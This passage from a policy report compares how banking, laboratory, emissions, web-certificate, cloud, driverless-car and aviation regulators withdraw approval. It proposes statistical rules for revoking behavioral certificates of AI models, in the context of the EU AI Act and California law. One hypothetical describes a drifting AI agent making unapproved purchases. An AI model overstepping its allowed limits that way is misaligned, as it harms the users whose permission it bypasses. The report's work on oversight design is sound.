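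Assuming that errors are independent makes the rule look better in one respect and worse in another. A badly calibrated instrument can get all five samples wrong, so the lab would fail every round and reach the sanction at the second. A single mistake that affects several samples, such as a switched label, can also make a good lab fail a round, which is a good reason to wait for a second failure.

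The samples also arrive labeled as tests. The rules require a lab to handle them like patients' samples and forbid it to discuss results with other labs before the deadline, but they cannot stop staff from taking extra care. A high score therefore shows that the lab can do the test well, but is weaker evidence of how well it does the test routinely. A certifier's hidden test pool gives better evidence of routine performance.

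The program sensibly protects labs from faulty samples. All labs receive the same material, so if too few agree on a result, the organizers do not count that sample against any lab. A certifier could do the same with a prompt on which its expert graders disagree.

### Smokestack monitors and missing hours

Federal rules (40 CFR Part 75) require large US power plants that burn coal or oil to measure their sulfur dioxide emissions continuously, with a monitor in the chimney producing a value for every hour. At the end of the year, the owner has to surrender one emission allowance for each ton emitted and pay a fine for each ton it cannot cover. The monitors run during normal operation, unlike the laboratory emissions tests that Volkswagen's software detected.

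A plant has to prove regularly that its monitor is accurate. Every day the monitor samples gas of known concentration, and in most quarters it has to read three different concentrations correctly. Once or twice a year, testers also compare it with separate reference instruments over at least nine runs, normally with a permitted error of 10%. If the monitor fails a check, the plant has to treat its readings as missing until the monitor passes again.

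The rules correct errors in one direction only. If the comparison shows that the monitor reads significantly too low, the plant multiplies later readings by

1 + (average shortfall / average monitor reading).

A monitor that averages 400 parts per million when the reference instruments average 420 gets a correction factor of 1.05. A monitor that reads too high gets no correction, so the owner has a reason to repair it.

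Missing hours receive substitute values that become less favorable as gaps grow longer and more frequent. The standard schedule for sulfur dioxide is as follows.

| Valid data in the last 8,760 operating hours | Length of the gap | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
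| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest of the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could produce |

A clean plant with a broken monitor will therefore lose some allowances for pollution it did not emit, but it keeps its permission to operate and can end the loss by repairing the monitor. The schedule leaves a small opening for abuse, since a plant with a good record could lose a few hours of data during a peak and have the average of two ordinary hours recorded instead.

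### What a certifier can borrow

Existing rules for missing data carry over well to model certification, but the certifier should follow the emissions rules rather than the banking ones. The Basel Committee counts a day as an exception whenever the bank cannot calculate its VaR or its result. If a certifier counted every unanswered prompt as a failure, ten timeouts in 1,000 prompts would make a model with a 1% failure rate appear to have a 2% rate. The graded schedule used for emissions is fairer. When a provider outage prevents one weekly test, the certifier could enter 10 failures, the average for a sound model. If outages recur, it could enter 14, the 90th percentile for such a model, and eventually 20, which triggers an alarm.

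These substitute values should lead only to alarms and restrictions. Nobody observed the failures, so if they were entered in a betting test, the test would no longer guarantee that a sound model almost never loses its certificate. A provider that keeps blocking tests can instead lose the certificate for blocking them.

The NRC's practice of keeping a breach open until inspectors have examined its cause also suits AI models. If a provider's failure rate rose to 3% for two weeks and then returned to 1% by itself, a rule based only on the latest score would close the case. Under the NRC's approach, the provider would still have to explain the rise, and a fault like the routing errors that affected Claude in 2025 would be less likely to return unnoticed.

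A certifier has far more observations than any of the three regimes that count failures. A bank produces 250 a year and a laboratory 15 per test, while a certifier that sends 1,000 prompts a week collects 52,000 a year. It can therefore distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate in days, which Basel supervisors cannot do reliably in a year. But the prompts all go to the same model and often to the same grader, so a single fault can affect thousands of them. The certifier therefore has plenty of evidence about the current failure rate but much less about how often a provider makes mistakes. In judging the provider, its position is closer to that of the nuclear regulator, who may see only a few events at each plant.

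Basel's error rates also depend on a known distribution. A correct 99% VaR figure has, by definition, a 1% chance of an exception, and the bank recalculates the figure daily so that this holds as its portfolio and markets change. A certifier's 1% reference is measured on one pool of prompts, so a harder batch raises the expected rate even if the model has not changed. The fixed 2% limit partly avoids this problem, provided that new prompts come from the same pool or the certifier adjusts for their difficulty.

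The comparison is weakest on measurement. A power plant can buy a cylinder of gas whose sulfur dioxide content is known, and a laboratory program can establish a target value for glucose, but nobody can supply an answer whose harmfulness is known to within 5%. Stored answers that people have graded come closest, but the graders disagree. The NRC's upper thresholds also require a model that converts an equipment failure into a probability of core damage. A certifier could copy the four colors, but without a comparable model it would have to set the boundaries between them by judgment.

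A newly published attack may cause many providers' AI models to exceed their limits in the same week, much as the events of March 2020 did with banks' VaR models. A certifier that monitors 200 models can see this pattern and should not conclude that 100 providers have become careless. However, it should not delete the failures as bank regulators deleted exceptions, because a harmful answer has already reached a user. A VaR exception is an error in a forecast, and the largest US banks made money overall on their trading in that period. A common cause could justify giving providers more time before revocation, but they would still have to repair their models, and the certifier could still restrict dangerous uses immediately. The certificate should state in advance who may declare a common cause, how many models it must affect and when the extra time ends.

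## Regimes that act on a grave event or repeated lapses in conduct

Some regulators withdraw approval when a provider doesn't report failures honestly or repair them on time, which a count of failures wouldn't show. Others act after a single disaster.

### Web authorities that broke their promises

When someone opens a secure website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm the site's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker decides which authorities to trust. If a browser stops trusting an authority, it shows a full-page warning to visitors to the sites of that authority's customers, so few customers would stay.

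Google sets no fixed number of lapses after which its Chrome browser stops trusting a certificate authority. Instead, it requires that an authority's value to users outweigh the risk of continuing to trust it. In the spring of 2024, Entrust, a long-established authority, faced complaints that it had issued certificates with errors and replaced them too slowly. Ben Wilson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave Entrust until June 7 to report how it would restore trust. He also urged it to set measurable targets for getting customers to use software that replaces certificates automatically.

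Google announced on June 27, in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. It cited six years of compliance failures, "unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress. Mozilla (2024) also decided against Entrust a month later, and Entrust replied that it would continue its improvement plan.

Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had no security implications, according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. He may have been right, since Google mentioned no forged certificate or stolen key in its notice. The argument for acting anyway is that an authority slow to withdraw harmless faulty certificates may be just as slow to withdraw dangerous ones.

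On May 30, 2025, Google announced the same step against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* notice repeats almost word for word the reasons Google gave for Entrust, but the behavior it describes is mainly from the previous year. Neither notice lists the individual failures, so another certificate authority could not tell from them how many lapses Google will tolerate.

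The browser makers were more careful with the websites that had bought the certificates. Chrome kept trusting Entrust certificates issued up to November 11, 2024, more than four months after the announcement. The cut-off for Chunghwa and Netlock was July 31, 2025, two months after the announcement. Chrome takes the date from timestamps in public logs, so an authority can't evade the cut-off by backdating a certificate. Companies can also keep trusting the authority on their own networks.

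Cloudflare (2024) gives a similar cut-off for Firefox, about three weeks after Chrome's. SSLMate, which sells certificate-monitoring tools, explains that such cut-offs are meant for an authority that has fallen short but is not immediately dangerous. Browsers accept certificates for at most 398 days, so the old ones expire and the browser maker can then remove the authority completely. SSLMate reports that Entrust's removal still caused more disruption than intended, and argues that browsers should have limited the expiration date instead of the issue date.

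Entrust kept many of its customers for a while by supplying them with certificates from another authority, SSL.com. In January 2025 a competitor, Sectigo, took over its public certificate business. In the discussion thread *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025), one participant asked which company would maintain the systems that customers used. A certifier would likewise have to ask who maintains the system if a provider that had lost its certificate began to resell another company's certified model.

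A cut-off date would suit a provider that keeps missing deadlines or making unannounced changes, but whose model still tests within its limits. The certifier could stop new customers from relying on the certificate after that date and let existing contracts run out. A cut-off date would not suit a model that tests outside its limits. Cut-off dates work for web certificates because a certificate that was sound when issued usually stays sound, but a model that has drifted gives harmful answers to existing customers as well as new ones.

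### FedRAMP's triggers and their replacement

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for US government agencies. For years it has required most providers to scan their systems for vulnerabilities every month and report the results. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Performance Management Guide* (2023) sets out four responses to poor performance. The first is a "detailed finding review", in which the provider explains a fault and its remedy. The second is a corrective action plan, which requires a root cause analysis and a schedule for repairs. The third is suspension, and the fourth is revocation, after which the provider has to apply as if for the first time.

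The guide lists 21 triggers with the minimum response to each. These are some of them.

| Trigger | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities rise by 20% from the baseline or by 10, whichever is greater | Review |
| Five or more high-impact vulnerabilities open for over 30 days | Review |
| Five or more high-impact vulnerabilities open for over 60 days | Corrective plan |
| Ten or more moderate vulnerabilities open for over 90 days | Review |
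| Ten or more moderate vulnerabilities open for over 120 days | Corrective plan |
| Four or more security incidents in six months | Review |
| An incident whose type or cause has occurred before | Corrective plan |
| Late notice of an incident | Corrective plan |
| An unreported change to the service | Corrective plan |
| Hiding known problems, or manipulating scans to avoid a trigger | Corrective plan |
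| Any trigger more than once in six months | Corrective plan |

The first trigger works like a reference value with a tolerance. A service that starts with 30 vulnerabilities reaches the trigger at 40, and one that starts with 200 reaches it at 240. The provider can ask for a new baseline but has to justify the request.

Fourteen of the 21 triggers lead directly to a corrective plan, and most of those concern the provider's conduct rather than its number of flaws. Four unrelated incidents in six months lead only to a review, while one incident reported late leads to a corrective plan. No trigger leads directly to suspension. Officials decide whether to suspend a provider after it has had a chance to reply, although in rare, severe cases they can act immediately. They can also grant more time to a provider that has tried in good faith. The minimum response to deliberately manipulating scans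 is a corrective plan, which seems mild.

The later *ConMon Performance Management* keeps the same triggers but lets each agency choose which to use. FedRAMP marked that page as legacy on June 24, 2026, when it released its Consolidated Rules for 2026. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* replaces the term "continuous monitoring" with "ongoing certification" because people equated monitoring with vulnerability scans. It also abolishes the old lists of planned repairs, which providers had mostly used to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. FedRAMP's preview of the rules gives more weight to whether an attacker could reach and exploit a flaw, and replaces requests to make significant changes with notifications.

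The new rules leave less room for extensions. In a June 2026 notice, FedRAMP (2026) called monthly scanning insufficient and made its new vulnerability rules mandatory from December 7, 2026, almost six months earlier than planned. A provider that isn't ready by then can keep its certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, but loses it if it still doesn't follow the rules. According to FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*, the final deadlines apply regardless of a provider's progress. The provider can regain its certification by showing that it now follows the rules, so this revocation works more like a suspension.

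FedRAMP has also made lapses more visible. Under the 2023 guide, its public marketplace showed suspensions but not reviews or corrective plans. Since July 17, 2026, FedRAMP has marked services that are under a corrective plan or in remediation and has published a history of each certification.

One of the new tests checks only whether providers answer their email. FedRAMP introduced it after urgent messages about a 2025 security directive failed to reach many of them. In July 2026, 652 services responded and 10 did not, even after four reminders and appeals through their government customers. FedRAMP (2026) named the ten and set revocation for August 5 (29 days after the first message) unless they sent a corrective plan. It did not name providers that answered late if they produced a plan in time.

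A certifier of AI models could copy this test at almost no cost. A missed message doesn't mean that a model has drifted, but a provider that nobody can reach for a month can't repair a model that has drifted. The test has almost no sampling error, and its false alarms come from faults such as a badly configured mailbox, which the provider can fix in a day.

### One injury in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped, then started to pull over with the woman underneath it, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

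Officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met with Cruise the next day. According to the suspension order by California DMV (2023), the video they saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, with immediate effect.

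Cruise replied that it had shared the full video promptly. In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate reported that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators but that poor internet connections had probably interfered. The firm also found that staff had relied on the video instead of describing the dragging aloud. If that is right, the omission was less calculated than it first looked, though the DMV still lacked the most important fact about the accident.

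The order gives the car's behavior and Cruise's silence as separate grounds. It states that the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, which is a much weaker claim than proof that they lack it. Cruise then had to show that it had corrected the fault. The suspension had no set end, and requesting a hearing would not pause it.

One accident is weak evidence of how often a fleet has accidents, but it can be much stronger evidence of what the software does in a given situation, because every car runs the same software. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars that November to change how they respond after a collision. A certifier can check a model's behavior in a given situation more directly by replaying a grave failure, as described earlier, without waiting for another person to be harmed.

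The suspension was also narrower than it could have been, since it left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). InsideEVs reports that the DMV had earlier asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it formally impose restrictions of this kind, such as limits on the number of cars or where they may drive, without suspending the whole permit.

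Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days and never regained its California driverless permits. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

### The DC-10 and the 737 MAX

On May 25, 1979, a DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered inspections, which found damaged engine mounts on other DC-10s. On June 6 it suspended the aircraft's type certificate, the approval of its design, which grounded every DC-10 in the United States. The FAA acted because it had reason to believe that the design might not meet the legal requirements, although it had not proved that the design was unsafe.

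Investigators traced the damage to a maintenance shortcut in which airlines removed the engine and its mount in one piece with a forklift, against the manufacturer's advice. The FAA banned the practice, required further inspections and restored the certificate on July 13, after 37 days.

The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report of December 1979 found that the mount was too easy to damage during maintenance and criticized the FAA's system for reporting such problems. Continental Airlines had repaired similar damage twice in the months before the crash, but the rules did not require it to tell the FAA. For the same reason, a certificate for an AI model should require providers to report near misses.

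The FAA moved more slowly with Boeing's 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, roughly one every three years. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

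China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed on March 12. The FAA said that evening that it had no basis for grounding the plane, but did so on March 13 after new satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. It prohibited flights without suspending the type certificate, though the effect on airlines was much the same as a suspension.

The FAA grounded the DC-10 twelve days after one crash, and the MAX 135 days after the first of two. The MAX decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the FAA believed that trained pilots could handle the fault until Boeing fixed it. But its own estimate of the risk was high for an airliner, and every aircraft had the same software. Requiring airlines to disable the software or stop flying the MAX would have been defensible in December.

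The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Boeing had to change the software so that it compared two sensors, and pilots needed new training. Lost trust probably added to the delay. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth over $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked. During the grounding, the FAA also took back the pre-delivery inspections of each new MAX, which it had delegated to Boeing.

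### Shifting the burden of proof

In each of these cases, the company's conduct mattered as much as the original fault. Entrust lost the browser makers' trust over errors that may never have endangered anyone. The DC-10 returned to service within weeks, once the FAA knew the cause and had a remedy that airlines could apply quickly. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, goes further in SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), saying that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to the government at all. Some companies had objected that they lacked the resources to fix such flaws within days.

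After a severe event, the regulators also stopped resolving doubt in the operator's favor, and a certifier can write the same change into its rules. Normally, an inconclusive result in the 4,000-prompt confirmation test leaves the certificate in force. After a confirmed grave failure or a proven concealment, the certifier could instead require 62 failures or fewer to keep the certificate, the same standard as for reinstatement. A model that still fails 1% of the time would nearly always pass, but one that fails 1.5% of the time would often need a larger test to clear it.

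This change is harder to apply when many people depend on the product. In *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, Dudley and Burke (2026) report that in late 2024 FedRAMP's reviewers found that Microsoft had not properly documented how its GCC High cloud service protected sensitive data. FedRAMP authorized the service anyway, largely because government agencies were already using it. The same pressure would apply to a decision to withdraw approval. Browser makers could be stricter with Entrust partly because its customers could buy certificates from many other authorities.

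### Discretion, pressure and bad faith

Critics of discretion object that a company can't plan around an unpublished threshold. Entrust knew that its lapses were adding up, but nobody could have told it which one would lead Google to stop trusting its certificates. The decision-maker may also have competing interests. Google, for example, runs its own certificate authority. Nothing suggests that this affected the Entrust decision, but a published threshold would make the suspicion easier to dismiss.

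Discretion can also favor the company. In 1972 a DC-10's cargo door blew open in flight over Ontario, and the crew landed the plane. The head of the FAA agreed informally with the manufacturer to rely on voluntary repairs instead of issuing a binding order. In 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. In 2019 Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to argue that the 737 MAX was safe. Trump still announced the plane's grounding himself the next day, but an operator shouldn't be able to argue its case privately with the person who makes the decision.

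One objection to fixed counts is that they miss bad faith and can even reward it. FedRAMP's old trigger was four incidents in six months. A provider that averages four independent incidents every six months has a 57% chance of reaching that trigger in any six-month period if it reports them all, but a 14% chance if it hides half. A stricter trigger would catch more honest providers without limiting how many incidents a dishonest one can hide.

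Both arguments are partly right, but about different lapses. Late reports, unannounced changes and missed deadlines are easy to count, and a regulator can publish limits for them in advance, as FedRAMP does with its triggers. Identifying concealment takes judgment, because a broken video link and a deliberate omission can look the same from outside. The certificate should list concealment as a ground for suspension, and a panel should hear the provider and then decide in writing whether it occurred. While the panel deliberates, the certifier can demand proof that the model is within its limit, because an honest provider with a sound model can supply that in a few days.

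## What current AI laws and certification schemes say about withdrawal

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's new law on AI verifiers specifies how many failures, or how much statistical evidence, should cause a model to lose its approval. Under the AI Act, an outside body can suspend or withdraw certificates, but few AI systems need one, and the requirements the certificates cover apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The table compares these laws with the American rules for medical devices.

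| What the law covers | Who checks it afterwards | Who can withdraw approval | Behavioral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk systems with an outside certificate | Provider and certifier | The certifier | None |
| EU: high-risk systems that providers assess themselves | Provider and national authorities | No certificate exists, but authorities can order the system off the market | None |
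| EU: general-purpose models | Provider and European Commission | No certificate exists, but the Commission can have a model restricted or recalled | None |
| California: organizations that verify AI | A state agency | The agency, but only from the verifier | None |
| US: medical devices with an approved change plan | Manufacturer and FDA | FDA | Only for planned updates, set device by device |

### Certificates under the EU AI Act

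The AI Act imposes its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and biometrics. The Act calls an outside certifier a "notified body".

According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a certificate lasts at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems, and a provider can extend it after a new assessment. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

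This sequence is close to the eight steps proposed earlier, but the law does not define what counts as finding a breach, so two notified bodies could both apply Article 44 as written and reach different results. Suppose each certifies a model with a true failure rate of 1.5% against a limit of 2%. If one body treats 20 failures in a weekly test as a finding, it would act against this compliant model after about eight weeks on average. If the other waits for 99 failures in 4,000 prompts, it would almost never act.

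The EU AI Act provides some material for a statistical rule. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, and Article 15 requires them to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A notified body could adopt these figures as its reference and limit. But the provider chooses them, and it would gain by declaring a modest accuracy, much as European carmakers gained by declaring high carbon dioxide values.

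Most Annex III systems will never have a certificate that could be withdrawn. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess their own compliance for every purpose on the list except biometrics. Biometrics providers can also assess themselves if they have fully applied the official technical standards. If a hiring system drifts, national authorities can order the provider to correct it or take it off the market, but no certifier monitors it. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other purposes, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

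When a notified body has approved a provider's quality management, the Act also requires periodic audits, and the body may run extra tests on the AI system during them. These audits are the closest the Act comes to retesting by the certifier, but it sets no interval for them.

National authorities supervise notified bodies, which offers some protection against lenient ones. A notified body must tell a national authority whenever it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate (law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*). If a notified body loses its own approval, the authority must make it suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 36*).

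### Changes that need a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A system that keeps learning in use does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and the first assessment covered.

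This rule does not cover drift that starts outside the system, such as Instacart's loss of accuracy when shoppers changed their habits. Article 44 covers such drift because it applies whenever a certified system stops meeting the requirements, whatever the cause.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research center CERRE, discusses harder cases. In one, a retailer uses the vendor's own settings to lower the shortlist cut-off in its hiring system, which may alter the risks although no code or training data has changed. In another, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring system with a newer one. Whether this replacement is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated.

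CERRE's hospital example is the most awkward for a certifier. One system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses those ratings to decide how readily to raise an alarm about them afterwards. The first system's vendor makes it more accurate by recalibrating it under an approved plan. The second system may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it. A certifier would therefore need to know which certified systems depend on one another, and retest the second when the first changes.

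CERRE suggests that official guidance could include quantitative thresholds where feasible, but proposes no figures. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, supported or contributed to the project. They would benefit from predictable rules, but so would the authorities that apply them.

The first assessment determines which later changes are exempt, so a provider has a reason to describe its plans broadly. If the provider wrote only that it may install newer models, almost any change would be exempt. A better plan would set a condition the certifier can test, for example that a new model may fail at most 62 of 4,000 fresh prompts.

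Since December 2022, American medical device law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. FDA guidance asks the manufacturer to describe the intended changes, how each will be tested, the criteria it must meet, and the risks. A change that follows the plan needs no new application. The criteria should compare each version with the original as well as the one before it, or the plan could permit the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

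These criteria are the closest thing to a statistical rule in the laws compared here, but they apply to an update before its release and do not show whether a device already in use has drifted. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including what should trigger a closer evaluation, but the request set no threshold.

### Monitoring, incidents and postponed dates

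*Article 72* of the AI Act requires providers to monitor their own high-risk systems continuously. They must collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. That template would be a good place to require a stated false-alarm rate and detection delay.

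Providers must also report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives a general limit of 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for the most serious cases, such as widespread infringements. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

The EU AI Act requires a malfunction to be reported only if it leads to a serious result, such as a death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. The draft guidance counts a significant drop in accuracy as a possible malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, but the drop alone would not require a report. A chat model whose compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 3% might therefore produce thousands of extra harmful answers without triggering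 a report.

Under the incident rules, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A behavioral certificate needs a similar rule, because a certifier cannot replay a grave failure on a version that the provider has overwritten. The provider could still protect users at once by switching to an older version, as long as it kept the faulty one.

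The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to Annex I systems from August 2, 2028, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment did not postpone the articles on certificates and incident reports, but these have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

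Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigns, even ones that would make a system safer. The exemption also still applies when a system gets worse because its surroundings have changed but its design has not.

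The delay is partly due to immature measurements. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies published the first standard for high-risk systems, on providers' quality management, in October 2026. The others are still in development.

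### General-purpose models

The AI Act doesn't require a certificate for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Providers must document their models and, if a model poses "systemic risk", must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power isn't tied to any failure rate. The European Parliament notes that the Commission has not requested technical standards for these models and instead points providers to a code of practice.

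CERRE observes that the rules on substantial modification rely on comparing a changed system with the one first assessed, and that general-purpose systems normally have no first assessment. A certifier would therefore normally have no official reference for a general-purpose model.

The 2026 amendment may offer another way to make a numerical threshold legally binding. It makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. During an investigation, a company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, the facts change or the company's information was misleading. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. For a company with annual sales of €10 billion, the maximum is about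 €1.4 million a day.

Suppose the AI Office investigates an image generator under the Act's new ban on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making sexual images of real people without consent. The provider could commit to keeping the safeguard's failure rate below a stated limit, with monthly tests by an outside auditor. This commitment would work much like a behavioral certificate with a threshold, although the law doesn't call it one. It would still need a rule for deciding when a monthly result above the limit counts as a breach.

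### How California's bill lost its power to decertify

California's SB 813 originally came much closer to a revocable certificate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the version of March 26, 2025. The state's attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and applications, and these organizations would have had to decertify any that no longer met their requirements. Each organization, rather than the bill, would have set the technical thresholds for updates that required a new certificate, in a plan that also had to explain how it would deal with noncompliance after certification.

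The attorney general could also have revoked a certifier's designation, for example if a model it had certified caused significant harm. That would have been a poor test. If a certifier had approved 200 sound models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing such harm in a year, the chance that at least one would do so is 87%. Nearly every large certifier would soon have kept its designation only at the attorney general's discretion.

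By June 2026 the bill had changed. In this version, a new state commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply, and developed procedures for suspending auditors or ending their registration (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). The criteria for the advanced standards included whether a system needed continued monitoring.

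The governor signed a narrower version on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no commission and no power to decertify a model. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The procedures have to consider six grounds:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
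- material misrepresentations
- conflicts of interest
- inadequate records
- conduct that calls the verifier's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
- lapses in cybersecurity

The law does not require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to be audited. The six grounds could still protect the quality of the audits that take place. They all concern the verifier's own conduct, which is fairer than blaming it for one harmful event. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed a companion bill the same day, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the framework a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected.

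In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fall short of high safety standards. Reversing a release would amount to revocation. Outside testers would examine models above a certain amount of computing power for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The framework that Anthropic published with the essay is milder. Its independent evaluators would publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report but could not withdraw anything.

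In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei added proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. The government would use that power before a model reaches users, so the law would still need a separate rule for models whose behavior drifts after release.

### Voluntary certificates

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI management normally lasts three years, with an audit at least once a year. Under ISO's general rules for certifying management systems, the certifier suspends the certificate if the company's management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or if the company refuses an audit. If the company does not fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

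These grounds combine persistence with severity, but they apply to a company's procedures, not its model's answers. If the model's failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, the company can keep its certificate by recording the rise and following its own procedures for handling it. Such a certificate is of little use to a hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe this week.

AIUC-1 is more relevant because its assessors test the AI agent itself, but quarterly tests leave long gaps. If the failure rate jumps from 1% to 3% at a random point in the quarter, the next test comes about six and a half weeks later on average. With 1,000 harmful requests a day, the agent would have given about 900 extra harmful answers by then. A persistence rule that requires two bad tests in a row would add at least another three months. A quarterly scheme therefore has to be able to act on a single test and follow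 it with a confirmation test within days. Hourly identity tests would help cover the weeks between quarterly tests.

### Proposals for revocable certificates

Several proposals include revocation, but they describe the sanction or the institutions in more detail than the evidence needed to revoke. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (January 2026) has the strongest sanction, loss of the right to operate. Its triggers are events that a regulator can recognize without statistics, such as an unapproved change, which excludes a failure rate that rises gradually over six months.

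K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed "autonomy certificates" in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (June 2025). Each certificate would cap how independently an agent may act at one of five levels, which range from the lowest, where the user directs the agent's work, to the highest, where the user only observes. A certifier could use these levels for a sanction short of revocation, though it would still need a threshold for applying it. For example, an agent that started making too many unapproved purchases could drop to a level at which a person has to approve each one.

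Fraunhofer FOKUS proposes an automated flow of evidence that would make it practical to run a CUSUM chart or a betting test, but somebody would have to choose one and set its error rates. Srivastava's R-BED, from November 2026, goes further by specifying responses to particular events. However, Srivastava calls the thresholds illustrative, so a certifier could not defend a revocation by citing them.

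The statistical research has the opposite gap. Richter and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms but give no procedure for sanctions. A certifier could fairly easily combine their test with the process in Article 44, but agreeing on which property to certify and what limit to set for it would be harder.

### Should certificates have teeth?

A certifier that can't withdraw a certificate has little influence over the provider after issuing it. Facchini's audit results were out of date within a year, while an EU certificate can last four or five years. Without a working power of withdrawal, such a certificate could easily remain valid after the model's behavior has changed, and the provider would have less reason to fix drift that its customers had not noticed.

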